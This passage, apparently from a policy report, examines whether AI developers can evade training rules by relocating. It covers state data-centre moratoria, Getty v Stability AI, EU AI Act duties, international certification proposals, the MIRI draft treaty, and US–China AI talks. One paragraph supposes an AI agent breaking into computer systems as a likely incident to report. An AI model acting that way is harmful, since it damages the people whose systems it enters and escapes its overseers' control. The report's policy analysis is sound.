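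On the day of the order, Tech:NYC, a group that represents Google and Meta among others, predicted that the pause would encourage companies to "move their investments elsewhere", according to WXXI News' *Hochul draws cheers, jeers over statewide data center moratorium* (2026). New York had few projects to lose. Reason's *New York Becomes the First State To Ban New Data Centers* (2026) cites a count of 148 existing data centres and only six in planning as of February. Some of the projects were large, however, including one of 500 megawatts in Genesee County, and Bisnow's *N.Y. Governor Signs First Statewide Data Center Moratorium, Halting $10B Of Development* (2026) puts the value of the halted development at $10 billion.

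Texas had far more to lose. In August Governor Greg Abbott ordered regulators to stop approving new data-centre connections to the main state grid until they had audited the applicants. More than 1,800 projects were waiting to connect, about 90 per cent of them data centres, according to Jacobs's *Texas hits pause on 1,800 data center projects*. They had asked for 474 gigawatts, more than five times the grid's record demand, so companies would probably never have built many of them. KERA News' *Gov. Abbott has ordered a 'pause' on data center approvals* (2026) reported possible delays for about 300 large data centres.

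*Texas data center pause puts 20% of US pipeline at risk* (Walton, 2026) reports an estimate by the research firm BloombergNEF that the pause put 20 per cent of planned US capacity at risk of delay. The estimate shows how much construction a place rule can hold up, but it cannot be used to calculate leakage because it does not measure how much construction moved to other states.

Some Texan developers with suitable plots may be able to stay in Texas by changing their power supply. The August order exempted data centres that supply their own power, and International Business Times UK's *Texas 'AI Epicentre' Pauses Data Center Connections* describes private on-site gas generators as a way round it. Later measures may close that route. Lacalle reports that Abbott also halted environmental permits in September, and that Gina Hinojosa, who defeated him in November, has promised a formal moratorium.

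## Rules on training against rules on sale: UK copyright law and the EU AI Act

UK copyright law applies to AI training based on where the copying happens. A developer that copies protected pictures or text onto a computer in Britain normally needs the owner's permission, but if it makes the same copies in the United States, American law applies instead. The EU AI Act's duties apply when a developer offers a model in the EU, wherever it trained the model.

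### Getty Images v Stability AI

Stability AI, a London company, released the image generator Stable Diffusion in 2022. Getty Images, a picture agency based in Seattle, accused it of taking 12 million pictures from Getty's website without permission to train the model. Getty sued in January 2023, and the High Court in London held a three-week trial in June 2025.

UK law distinguishes primary infringement, such as making a copy, from secondary infringement, such as importing a copy that somebody else made. Getty's main claim was that Stability had infringed its copyright by copying the pictures during training. Stability did not deny copying them, but argued that none of the copying took place in the UK.

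Getty had some reason to doubt that all the training had taken place abroad, because some of Stability's employees and contractors worked in Britain. But according to Mondaq's *Getty Images vs. Stability AI*, the training process was complicated and Stability had kept limited records, so Getty struggled to establish what had happened where. Getty also failed to follow up leads in Stability's documents correctly, and could not ask the judge to draw conclusions from the gaps. At trial, Stability's witnesses gave fairly convincing evidence that all the training had run on cloud servers outside the UK, and that nobody had needed to download the training data to a British computer.

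Getty dropped the training claim at the end of the trial. It also dropped a claim about the images the model produced, after Stability agreed to block the prompts in question. Its claim under database right, which separately protects collections of data, also ended because it was "inherently linked" to the abandoned claims, according to Hogan Lovells' *Getty Images (US) Inc v. Stability AI Ltd (High Court)*.

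The judge, Mrs Justice Joanna Smith, therefore never decided whether a developer may train on protected works in the UK without a licence. Her order of January 2026 dismissed the training claims and recorded that Getty had pursued them until closing submissions before abandoning them, according to the law firm CMS. The University of London's *AI, Copyright and the Limits of UK Law* (2026) concludes that UK copyright law will not reach companies that train abroad.

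A permit office enforcing a rule based on where training happens would also have to prove where a run happened, largely from records that the developer keeps. Getty said it had spent millions of pounds pursuing one company. A public regulator could do better if the law let it inspect sites and required developers to log where each stage of training ran. But better evidence would not have helped Getty if, as the witnesses said, Stability had trained abroad. Stability kept its headquarters in London and rented Amazon's computers elsewhere, which is the mildest and cheapest kind of relocation.

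### Importing a model trained abroad

Getty's remaining copyright claim concerned what happened after training. UK law can treat an article imported into the UK as an infringing copy if making it there would have infringed copyright. Getty argued that this described Stable Diffusion's weights (Adde 2026, *Getty Images v Stability AI*). If the court had agreed, the law would have worked much like a rule on sale, because a developer could have trained a model abroad but not brought it into Britain.

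In her judgment of 4 November 2025, Smith accepted part of this argument. She held that a model can be an "article" under the law even though it is intangible. But she found that Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy, because it does not store or reproduce any of Getty's pictures.

According to the UK government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), she also found that a model is imported only if people in the UK can download it. A company that keeps its weights on American servers and lets British customers use them over the internet does not import the model. Most leading developers sell access this way, so the import rule would not apply to them even if their models did contain copies.

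The finding that the model held no copies depended on the evidence about Stable Diffusion. In *GEMA v OpenAI*, the Munich Regional Court found that a model had memorised song lyrics. A British court given similar evidence might decide that a model is an infringing copy.

Getty won only on trade marks, because early versions of Stable Diffusion had put Getty's watermark on some of the images they generated. The judge called her findings "both historic and extremely limited in scope", Castanet's *Stability AI largely wins UK court battle against Getty Images* reports. The trade mark claim did not depend on where the training had happened, because it was about images supplied to users in Britain.

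Smith gave Getty permission to appeal on secondary infringement but refused Stability permission to appeal on trade marks, according to Mondaq's *Getty granted permission to appeal secondary copyright infringement findings*. Getty argues that a model can be an infringing copy without containing a copy of a work. Smith thought the point could have "far-reaching ramifications" for AI models and other software, Tobitt (2025) reports. The Court of Appeal will hear the case in 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions*. Lewis Silkin does not expect a decision until 2027 (*The Manchester Creative Industries AI Summit*, 2026).

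If Getty wins, UK copyright law could cover many models trained abroad. A developer that published its weights would be importing them into Britain, but a competitor that kept its weights abroad and sold access would not be, unless the Court of Appeal also changed the meaning of importation.

### The British government's position

The UK government considered legislating on the sale of AI models trained abroad, but decided to wait. Its report of 18 March 2026 followed a consultation that received 11,520 responses. Large AI firms said they trained their foundation models outside the UK, usually in the United States. Copyright owners, including the Publishers' Association, argued that selling such a model in the UK already infringed copyright or should be treated as infringement.

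The government proposed not to amend copyright law "at this time" for systems developed abroad. It feared that some developers would withdraw from the UK, and that others would release models late or with fewer features. British start-ups often adapt foreign models for particular uses, so they would be among the first to suffer. The government also wanted to see the outcome of the Getty appeal and of lawsuits in other countries.

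The government also considered a market-access rule, which would keep a model off the British market unless it complied with British rules. It compared this to the rules for medicines, electronics and cars, but thought enforcement would be complex and would probably need a regulator. Parliament had rejected similar amendments in 2025.

Andy Burnham replaced Keir Starmer as prime minister in July 2026. By late October he had not set out a policy on copyright and AI, according to Lewis Silkin, but he had convened a summit in Manchester to discuss minimum conditions for training on creative work.

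The report also suggests that a rule based on where training happens burdens small domestic firms most. A large developer can compare countries' laws, energy costs and computing capacity before deciding where to train, whereas a small one may lack the money and legal advice to go abroad. The UK government also notes that British firms which fine-tune models on specialist data are less able to move that work. A training permit that applied only within the country could likewise bind the developers least able to leave, whatever their safety record, if its threshold were low enough to cover them.

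The Delhi High Court gave the location of servers less weight. In July 2026 it heard a claim by the Indian news agency ANI that OpenAI had trained on its reports without permission. OpenAI cited the Getty case and argued that Indian courts had no jurisdiction over the training because its servers were abroad. The court disagreed. According to Remfry & Sagar's *ANI v. OpenAI* (2026), the court treated storage on American servers as the last step in a process that began with access to works in India and led to answers for Indian users. The court said that accepting OpenAI's argument would let infringers evade Indian law by moving that step abroad.

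The Delhi ruling established only that the court could hear the case. The court refused ANI's request for an interim order and has not yet decided whether OpenAI infringed copyright. Still, a court that took the same approach might apply a permit law to a training run abroad if the developer had prepared the run at home.

### What the EU AI Act attaches to a sale

Under Article 2, the EU AI Act applies to any provider that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market, regardless of where the provider is based or where the model was trained. Putting a model on the market includes giving it away in the course of a commercial activity.

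Under Article 51 of the AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to have "high-impact capabilities" and therefore to pose systemic risk. The Commission can also classify a model trained with less compute as posing systemic risk, based on other evidence such as benchmark results or its number of users. Providers of these models have duties on top of those that apply to all general-purpose models.

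The table lists the main duties an American laboratory would have if it trained a model with 10^26 FLOP in Abu Dhabi and wanted to sell it in France.

| When | What the laboratory must do |
|---|---|
| Within two weeks of passing 10^25 FLOP, or of knowing that it will | Notify the Commission (Article 52) |
| Before the model goes on the EU market | Appoint a representative in the EU (Article 54) |
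| From release | Keep technical documentation, inform companies that build on the model, follow a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data (Article 53) |
| From release | Evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents (Article 55) |

The notice can be due long before release. If the run lasts 90 days at a steady speed, it passes 10^25 FLOP on the ninth day, so the latest possible deadline is around day 23. A laboratory normally reserves the computing in advance and knows that it will pass the threshold, so the two-week notice period may end before training starts. The laboratory can argue in the notice that its model exceptionally poses no systemic risk, but it does not have to stop the run while the Commission considers this.

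The timing of the duty to notify is less clear for a laboratory that has not decided whether to sell in the EU. Article 2 exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, so the laboratory could plausibly argue that the duty did not apply until it planned a European release.

The AI Act's copyright duty addresses training done abroad, the problem that defeated Getty. Article 53 requires a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including respecting owners' opt-outs from data mining. Recital 106, part of the Act's introductory text, says this applies "regardless of the jurisdiction" where the copying for training took place, so that nobody gains an advantage in the EU by training under weaker copyright rules elsewhere.

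Recitals help courts interpret a law but do not create duties on their own. A developer could argue that EU copyright law does not govern copies made in Texas, so a policy for complying with that law need not cover them. The recital answers that argument, but the EU's courts would have to decide how much weight to give it. The duty also differs from Getty's claim because the Commission enforces it, and a breach does not by itself entitle a picture agency to damages.

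### The Commission's powers since August 2026

The duties for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them with fines until a year later. Models already on the EU market when the duties began have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

The Commission can now demand documents and evaluate a model itself, if necessary with access to its source code. It can ask the provider to reduce a risk, to restrict the model's availability, or to withdraw the model from the market. A provider that deliberately or negligently breaks the rules or ignores such a request can be fined up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €50 billion, the maximum would be €1.5 billion.

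Little public evidence yet shows how the Commission will use these powers. Before it fines a provider, it must set out its preliminary findings and let the provider respond. The provider can then challenge the fine in the EU's Court of Justice. A first case could easily take longer than the four months since August. The UK government reviewed the EU's approach in March and called it "still in its infancy". Developers still have few decisions from which to judge the risk of a penalty.

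A fine is also harder to collect from a developer with no presence in the EU. Google and Microsoft have offices, customers and bank accounts there. A foreign newcomer with none of these might ignore the fine, although it would risk losing any European business it had hoped to build. The duty to appoint a representative gives the Commission someone to contact, but the representative does not have to pay the provider's fines.

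### A market rule as a screen

Under the AI Act, a developer that needs European customers must send the same notice and do the same tests whether it trains in Abu Dhabi, Texas or Paris, so moving the run does not lower the compliance cost C in the break-even condition. Stability's defence, that the training took place elsewhere, would be irrelevant under the Act.

The EU AI Act does not restrict who may train a model. Article 52 gives the Commission no power to refuse a training run, so a laboratory with a poor safety record can notify the Commission and continue training.

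The Act does not require approval for release either. The provider of a general-purpose model does its own evaluation and can release the model without a regulator's authorisation, which a drug company needs before selling a new medicine. The EU could add an approval stage without changing the Act's geographical reach.

The early notice could still be useful to a government that wanted to screen developers, because the government would learn of a planned large run, wherever the chips were, if the developer intended to sell in its market. A permit law could turn that notice into an application by barring from the market any model whose developer had not obtained permission before training. The developer could still train without permission, but would know from the start that it could not sell the model there.

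### Models kept out of the EU

Some developers have chosen to forgo European users, at least temporarily. Google released its chatbot Bard in the United States and Britain in March 2023 but not in the EU until July, after the Irish data protection authority had raised privacy questions. OpenAI released its video generator Sora in December 2024 but did not offer it in the EU or the UK until about two months later.

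Apple said in June 2024 that it would hold back Apple Intelligence features in the EU. It blamed the Digital Markets Act, which requires the largest platforms to open some of their services to competitors. The features reached European iPhones in spring 2025.

In July 2024, Meta said it would not release its next multimodal Llama models, which process images as well as text, in the EU because it considered European regulators too unpredictable. When it published Llama 3.2 that September, it did not license the multimodal versions to people living in the EU or companies based there. Europeans could still use products that other companies had built with those models. Meta kept the same restriction for Llama 4 in April 2025.

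These cases are weak evidence about the AI Act because they all began before its duties for general-purpose models applied. The main complaints concerned privacy and competition law. But Google, OpenAI and Apple came back within months, which suggests the market was worth the cost of complying once they knew what the rules required.

They also show that keeping a model out of a market does not always prevent its training. Meta had already trained the models it withheld, and people in the rest of the world could download them. European users and start-ups suffered much of the harm from the decision, and the British government fears the same would happen under a similar rule in the UK.

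### Internal use and sales elsewhere

The EU AI Act largely does not apply to a model that is never put on the EU market. A developer could train a model in Texas, use it only in its own American offices, and have no obligations to the Commission. The same is true of a new company that sells its model only in Asia.

The boundary is less clear when a company uses a model internally and sells the results in Europe. Recital 97 exempts a company's own model if the company uses it only for internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 count a model as being on the market if the internal processes are essential to such a product or service in the EU. A bank that used an unreleased model to decide on loans for German customers would probably be covered.

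A laboratory that used an unreleased model to design its successor could argue that only the successor was essential to its product. The Commission could reply that the recital also says models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties. But Article 2, the binding text, still requires someone to put a model on the market, so the Commission probably could not act against a model based on the recital alone.

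A developer can also sell much of a large model's ability without selling the model itself. In *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute*, Harned describes one way to do this, distillation, in which a large "teacher" model trains a smaller "student" that is nearly as capable. Suppose the teacher took 5 × 10^25 FLOP to train and stays in the developer's American offices, while the student took 5 × 10^24 and is sold in France. The student's compute alone is below the threshold for systemic risk, so the developer would owe only the ordinary duties for it.

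The Act's recitals count the computing used to generate synthetic data, so the student's total should include the computing the teacher used to produce training examples. The total may still fall below 10^25, because generating examples usually takes far less computing than training the teacher did, and it is less certain that the teacher's own training counts. The Commission could instead classify the student on the basis of its performance, as Harned notes. That would bring the student under regulation, but the larger model would remain in use in America without any European check.

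### Acting against published weights

Under the Commission's guidelines, a developer can put a model on the EU market by uploading its weights to a public repository. The Act relaxes some documentation duties for open-source models, but not for those with systemic risk. A developer that publishes the weights of a model trained with 10^26 FLOP must therefore still notify the Commission, evaluate the model and appoint an EU representative.

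If the company does not, the Commission can ask it to withdraw the model and fine it for refusing. That may work against a company with European business, but copies will already be on other people's computers. The Commission could also press the repository to remove the files. But the AI Act regulates providers, not the websites that host their models, so the Commission might have to rely on the EU's separate rules for illegal content online.

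A national authority may achieve little against a model once its weights are public. In January 2025 Italy's data protection authority ordered the Chinese company DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' personal data, after the company had said that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The app disappeared from Italian app stores, but DeepSeek had already published the weights of its R1 model, so Italians could still download them or use versions that other companies hosted. The order covered personal data and did not attempt to ban the weights, but a ban would have met the same difficulty.

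A regulator has more power over European companies that use the weights in their products. Under the guidelines, if a developer clearly excludes the EU from the distribution and use of its model, as Meta did in part with its licence, another company that builds the model into a system and sells that system in the EU counts as the model's provider and takes on the provider's duties. That company may be unable to meet them, because it did not train the model and may know little about the training data, so a cautious company would choose another model.

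This approach can keep a non-compliant model out of most commercial products in the EU, but, like the American bills, it cannot stop people from running its weights at home.

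## Proposals for international coverage

The EU can keep a model off its market, and the United States can deny chips to a foreign data centre, but neither can cover every country where a developer might train. Two published proposals would have many governments apply the same rules. One would certify countries that regulate AI to a common standard and restrict trade with the others. The other would prohibit large training runs everywhere.

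### Certifying countries

In *International Governance of Civilian AI*, Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023) propose an International AI Organization that would set minimum standards for civilian AI. It would certify countries whose laws meet the standards and whose regulators can enforce them. National regulators would still oversee the companies, so a company would not have to reveal its secrets to an international inspector. A country too small to run its own regulator could ask the organisation to monitor companies on its behalf.

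Trager and colleagues sketch a version in which a certified country would license models trained with more than about 10^24 operations, the firms that train them, and data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. A developer would describe its training procedure, data and hardware to the regulator before training began, so the licence would work much like a training permit.

The data-centre licence matters most for preventing developers from moving training abroad to avoid a permit, because an operator could not rent computing to an unlicensed firm or for an unlicensed project. If Norway were certified, an American laboratory that the United States had refused would need a Norwegian licence before it could rent a cluster there. Norway might still grant one, since a minimum standard does not oblige one country to follow another's refusals. Existing export-control groups have a "no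 undercut" policy to keep buyers refused by one exporter from turning to another. Members could adopt a similar rule for permits to stop a developer from taking a refused run to another member.

The suggested limits date from 2023 and would cover much smaller projects than the American bills. On the earlier assumptions, a run of 10^24 FLOP needs about 320 H100s for 90 days and costs $1.4–2.1 million. The limit for data centres is already too loose by comparison, because 1,000 H100s would take only a month to perform 10^24 operations, while 1,000 of Nvidia's older A100s would take about three. Trager and colleagues note that a limit on total computing speed might work better than a limit on the number of chips.

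### Why a country would join

Each member would ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries, and could deny those countries advanced chips. Suppose, with invented figures, that a country earns $2 billion a year by hosting developers who cannot get a licence elsewhere, and $10 billion by selling AI-related products abroad. If members buy 10 per cent of those products, the country loses $1 billion a year by staying out, less than it earns from hosting. If they buy 30 per cent, it loses $3 billion and would do better to join. Every large market that joins makes staying out more expensive, even if no member withholds chips.

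International agreements are often weakly enforced because each member would rather leave the burden of punishing violators to the others. Trager and colleagues suggest making enforcement of the trade restrictions a condition of certification, so that a member that kept trading freely with uncertified countries would lose its own certificate. Members would then enforce the restrictions by default and would have to organise to avoid doing so.

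Trager and colleagues acknowledge that the scheme could collapse if a few important members left. In the example, if a large market left and the members' share of purchases fell from 30 to 15 per cent, the country would gain by leaving too. The United States abandoned its Diffusion Rule four months after publishing it, so other governments would have some reason to worry about relying on American membership.

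### The precedents in aviation, shipping and finance

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, audits how well each country oversees aviation safety and publishes the results, but it does not enforce its standards itself. The US Federal Aviation Administration can ban a country's airlines from the United States if that country falls short of ICAO's standards, and China accepts foreign flight crews' licences only if they meet ICAO's minimum requirements. The International Maritime Organization similarly audits countries, and ports can detain or turn away ships from those that fail.

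The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) sets standards against money laundering and puts countries with weak controls on a "grey" or "black" list. It assesses countries on 11 practical outcomes as well as on their laws. An AI organisation that also assessed outcomes could refuse to certify a country that had passed a permit law but approved every application without reading it.

These precedents suggest that the incentives could work, but AI products are harder to stop at a border than aircraft or ships. A company could use an unlicensed model in an uncertified country to write ordinary business software, and a customs authority could not tell from the software how the company had written it. Trager and colleagues accept that controls on software would have to develop further. Their scheme also exempts AI built under a government's direct authority for military or intelligence purposes, so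 a state could keep some of its largest training runs outside the scheme.

The major powers agree less about AI than about air safety. Some of them might use the audits to learn about rivals' technology. Trager and colleagues suggest reserving board seats for the countries with the most advanced AI industries, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does for the countries most advanced in nuclear technology.

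A more immediate problem is that the most likely founders do not meet the suggested standard. In 2023 Trager and colleagues expected domestic licensing, or something close to it, to emerge within a few years. As of December 2026, neither the United States nor the EU requires a licence to train a model, so both would have to change their laws before they could demand that other countries require one.

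### The MIRI draft agreement

In November 2025 four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that studies the dangers of very advanced AI, proposed a much stricter design in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). They want to halt progress towards AI substantially smarter than humans, possibly for decades, because catastrophe is the most likely outcome if anyone builds such an AI with present methods, according to MIRI's *Summary* (2026). Many experts think the risk is much lower, but Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10 per cent chance of human extinction would justify the agreement.

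*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), a predecessor to the draft, would also have prohibited training above one threshold and regulated it above a lower one. It took some of its principles from the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons.

The table shows the MIRI limits and what they mean on the earlier assumptions.

| Training compute | Treatment under the draft | Equipment for a 90-day run |
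|---|---|---|
| Below 10^22 FLOP | No approval or monitoring | Up to about 3 H100s |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Approval and monitoring | About 3 to 320 H100s |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Prohibited | More than about 320 H100s |

The draft agreement's upper limit on training runs is one-hundredth of the usual American threshold. Epoch AI estimates that training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 operations, so its developer could not have trained it under the agreement. The draft would therefore bar all developers from training frontier models, rather than permit some to do so. Developers could still get permits for smaller runs and keep using existing models.

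Scher and colleagues propose that governments begin by locating AI chips. Police and intelligence agencies would combine sales records, compulsory declarations, electricity use, whistleblowers' reports and short-notice inspections. They would also track new chips from the factory onwards. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100s, or the equivalent, outside a monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect many universities and ordinary companies.

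At first, inspectors would have continuous physical access to the monitored chips so they could check whether the owner was running an existing model or training a new one. Scher and colleagues hope that tamper-resistant devices on the chips will later reduce the need for visits. They reject a voluntary register because neither the United States nor China would believe the other had declared everything.

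A single unmonitored group of 16 H100s, at 40 per cent utilisation, would need about five years to perform 10^24 operations. But Scher and colleagues cite research that the compute needed for a given capability falls by two-thirds each year. After three years at that pace, a model that now takes 10^24 operations would take about 3.7 × 10^22, and the same 16 chips could train it in ten weeks. The draft therefore also restricts research on better training methods. Scher and colleagues say restricting research is normally a bad idea, but think it is necessary here. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills, and propose interviews and whistleblower programmes to check what those people work on.

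The United States and China would lead the agreement through an executive council, which other powers could join later. Members would offer signatories security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. They would deny chips and chipmaking equipment to countries that stayed out, and could add sanctions and visa bans. If a government still seemed to be working towards superintelligence, members could take stronger action to disrupt the project. That threat would risk war and be least credible against a nuclear power.

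Scher and colleagues concede that the plan would give up America's lead, could expose sensitive information, and currently has no political support. They propose starting with transparency and confidence-building measures and adding restrictions in stages. They also acknowledge that keeping existing chips in use is risky, because a government that left the agreement could quickly start a large training run.

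### What the chip suppliers could enforce

A group of countries could enforce some of these rules without every country joining, because making an advanced AI chip requires companies from several countries, and few other companies can replace them.

| Country | Main contribution | Effect of refusing to supply |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Chip designs from Nvidia and AMD, design software, factory equipment | Blocks most new AI chips, including foreign ones made with US technology |
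| Taiwan | TSMC's factories, which make most of the most advanced chips | Stops new deliveries within months |
| Netherlands | ASML, the only maker of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuits | Keeps an outsider from building the most advanced factories |
| Japan | Specialised chemicals and factory equipment | Slows an outsider's chip production |
| South Korea | Most high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need to work at full speed | Leaves an outsider's chips short of memory |

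The foreign direct product rule already gives the United States much of this power legally, but allies' cooperation would make it more reliable. Dutch and Japanese officials can inspect their own factories and prosecute their own exporters, whereas the United States often has to rely on threats. The Netherlands and Japan set a precedent in 2023, when both introduced their own controls on advanced chipmaking equipment, the year after the United States restricted exports of such equipment to China.

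Together, the five suppliers could require anyone who buys chips for a large cluster to register them and to turn away developers without a permit. Trager and colleagues recommend a similar registry, with a unique number for each piece of hardware. A data centre in Abu Dhabi or Norway that broke these conditions would lose its future chip supplies. Most operators would probably comply, since they plan to expand and will eventually need newer chips.

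Such a coalition would have less influence over an owner who needs no more chips. A site with 32,000 H100s could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP every 90 days until the equipment wore out. It would soon fall behind the leaders, because a run of 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP, the unofficial guess for a 2026 frontier model, would take it more than three years. The suppliers could therefore prevent outsiders from doing the largest runs much more easily than they could enforce a fixed threshold of 10^26 FLOP. Training spread over many sites would also be harder to detect.

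The coalition would also need a few host countries. In March 2025, only about a tenth of the world's AI supercomputer performance was outside the United States and China. If the main countries hosting that tenth required permits, an American developer refused a permit at home would have very few places left to rent a suitable cluster. The minimum coalition for stopping relocation seems to be the United States, the other four suppliers, and perhaps half a dozen hosts such as Norway, the United Kingdom, India and the Gulf states.

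The five suppliers might not all agree, however. Their companies would lose sales, and South Korea and Taiwan have large businesses in China that Beijing could punish. The United States would also have to accept the permit rule for its own developers, because Taiwan would be unlikely to enforce it on other countries' developers if American ones were exempt.

### If China stays out

If China stayed out of an international agreement, American laboratories would still have little opportunity to train there, because Chinese developers have few chips to spare. A laboratory that did train there would also have to trust a rival country with its model, and would probably break American export rules or a developer rule.

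The effect on competition would be larger. Huawei's chip output alone would support several runs of 10^26 FLOP at once, and a Chinese developer could offer a model to customers whom an American firm had hoped to serve before it was denied a permit. Certified countries could block imports of the model, but a company like ByteDance earns most of its revenue in China, so it would survive the loss of foreign markets.

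Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused without China, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused without worldwide enforcement, they expect another country would catch up in a couple of years. These are rough guesses based on how models compared in 2025, and a developer that caught up with today's best models would not necessarily have reached superintelligence.

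The six-month estimate assumes a complete halt, so it overstates what the United States would lose by requiring permits. If most American applicants received permits, they would keep advancing while Chinese firms competed for the business of the few that were refused. A permit regime could therefore operate without China, though the United States would lose some customers and some dangerous models would be trained in China.

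The MIRI draft agreement by Scher and colleagues aims to prevent anyone from building superintelligence, so it needs China as a member, and it makes China a founder. Even on the lower of the two earlier estimates of Huawei's output, one year's chips could carry out about 500 training runs at the draft's upper limit at the same time.

### Agreement first or law first

Some people in the industry would accept strict limits only if other countries adopted them too. The findings of S. 4214, a U.S. Senate bill, include statements to this effect by Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. The sponsors chose these remarks to support their bill, and the text gives them only briefly, so it may leave out qualifications.

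Amodei's condition concerned other countries, and Hassabis's covered other companies as well. A domestic law could meet part of Hassabis's condition because it would bind Google's American competitors without a treaty. But he also wanted to know that the others had paused. He was in effect asking for verification, which a law in one country cannot provide abroad.

The superintelligence bill from Representative Greg Casar and Sanders would first impose the ban and pause in the United States, then direct the new AI department to work with the State Department on international agreements, Roll Call reports. Others put more emphasis on diplomacy. Representative Ro Khanna has called for an agreement with China on basic inspections and safety standards. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, wants an "enforceable, verifiable" deal between Trump and Xi Jinping. He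 praised the bill's sponsors but did not endorse their ban.

An open letter of March 2023, which the findings of S. 4214 also quote, combined the two approaches. More than 1,000 signatories, including Elon Musk, asked for a public, verifiable pause covering all the main developers. If the developers could not arrange one quickly, the signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium. They did not say that governments should wait for one another.

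The case for waiting is that a country that limits itself gives up something it could have traded. If American developers had already stopped, China could gain from the pause without offering anything in return. A domestic ban might also be hard to lift if talks failed, because companies would already have moved staff and money elsewhere.

A country that waits for every other country to agree may wait indefinitely. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 cannot take effect until 44 named countries have ratified it, and it is still not in force. For the gases that damage the ozone layer, national law came first. The United States banned most aerosols containing them in 1978, nine years before the Montreal Protocol, which limited production internationally and barred members from importing the gases from non-members. Manufacturers could find other propellants fairly cheaply, so the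 example is better evidence for a modest first law than for a costly one.

Domestic law also makes an agreement easier to carry out. Trager and colleagues assume that the leading AI countries will set up regulators first, because the international body would certify national systems that already exist. Without a permit law, the United States could keep a negotiator's promise to restrict large runs only if Congress acted.

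Whether the United States should adopt a domestic rule before an international agreement probably depends on how much of the American lead the rule would sacrifice. A permit that careful developers can get in a few weeks sacrifices little, so there is not much reason to delay it until China agrees. A complete pause could give up most of the lead. Congress could reduce that risk by passing the permit requirement at once and letting a pause begin only when China had adopted a comparable pause. The moratorium in S. 4214, by contrast, would take effect without waiting for other countries.

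### The US–China dialogue

Trump and Xi agreed to start government talks on AI when they met in Beijing in May 2026, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said then that one aim was to keep powerful models away from "non-state actors". Xi and President Biden had agreed in 2024 that humans must control any decision to use nuclear weapons, but little further cooperation followed.

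The two leaders developed the plan further in Washington in September. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House promised a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" by November. Mint's *US-China AI hotline* reports that China's foreign ministry confirmed a round of talks that month and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The ministry said it respected Washington's choice of the term "super intelligence", though Beijing still says "artificial intelligence".

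In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said that to set up the channel, each government would first have to make its main AI companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then need to agree which incidents to pass on. He suggested that an AI agent breaking into computer systems in either country would be a likely trigger. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, thought September's limited results might be close to the most the relationship allows, because China still believes it can catch up.

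On 10 November Bessent described the dialogue's aims in a speech in New York. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. He made no commitment to slow development, according to *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026). Shared testing methods could eventually help with release approval, because each government would better understand the other's test results. However, neither government could use these methods to find out who was training which models.

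Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reports that Bessent said afterwards they had agreed AI should never take major military action autonomously. Trump announced the next day that they would also set up "joint guardrails". This was a change from September, when he told the UN that he opposed a "globalist scheme" to control AI. But KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of what the guardrails would require, when the governments would negotiate them or how they would apply.

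Neither government has announced a training threshold, a permit requirement or inspections as a result of the talks. Chips remain a source of conflict. The United States introduced its rule on remote access only days before the Shenzhen meeting. Mint reports that the Treasury, whose head leads the dialogue, helped write it. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* reports that analysts think Beijing is ready to respond to further restrictions with similar measures. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, the two leaders were expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

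Trump also promised at the same briefing that the United States would not allow its companies to build data centres abroad, which could affect relocation more directly than the guardrails. He did not explain how this would fit with his administration's July rule on chips for the UAE. Unless the ban also covered the use of foreign-owned data centres, companies could still rent them. OpenAI, for example, could train in Abu Dhabi on chips that G42 had bought and installed.
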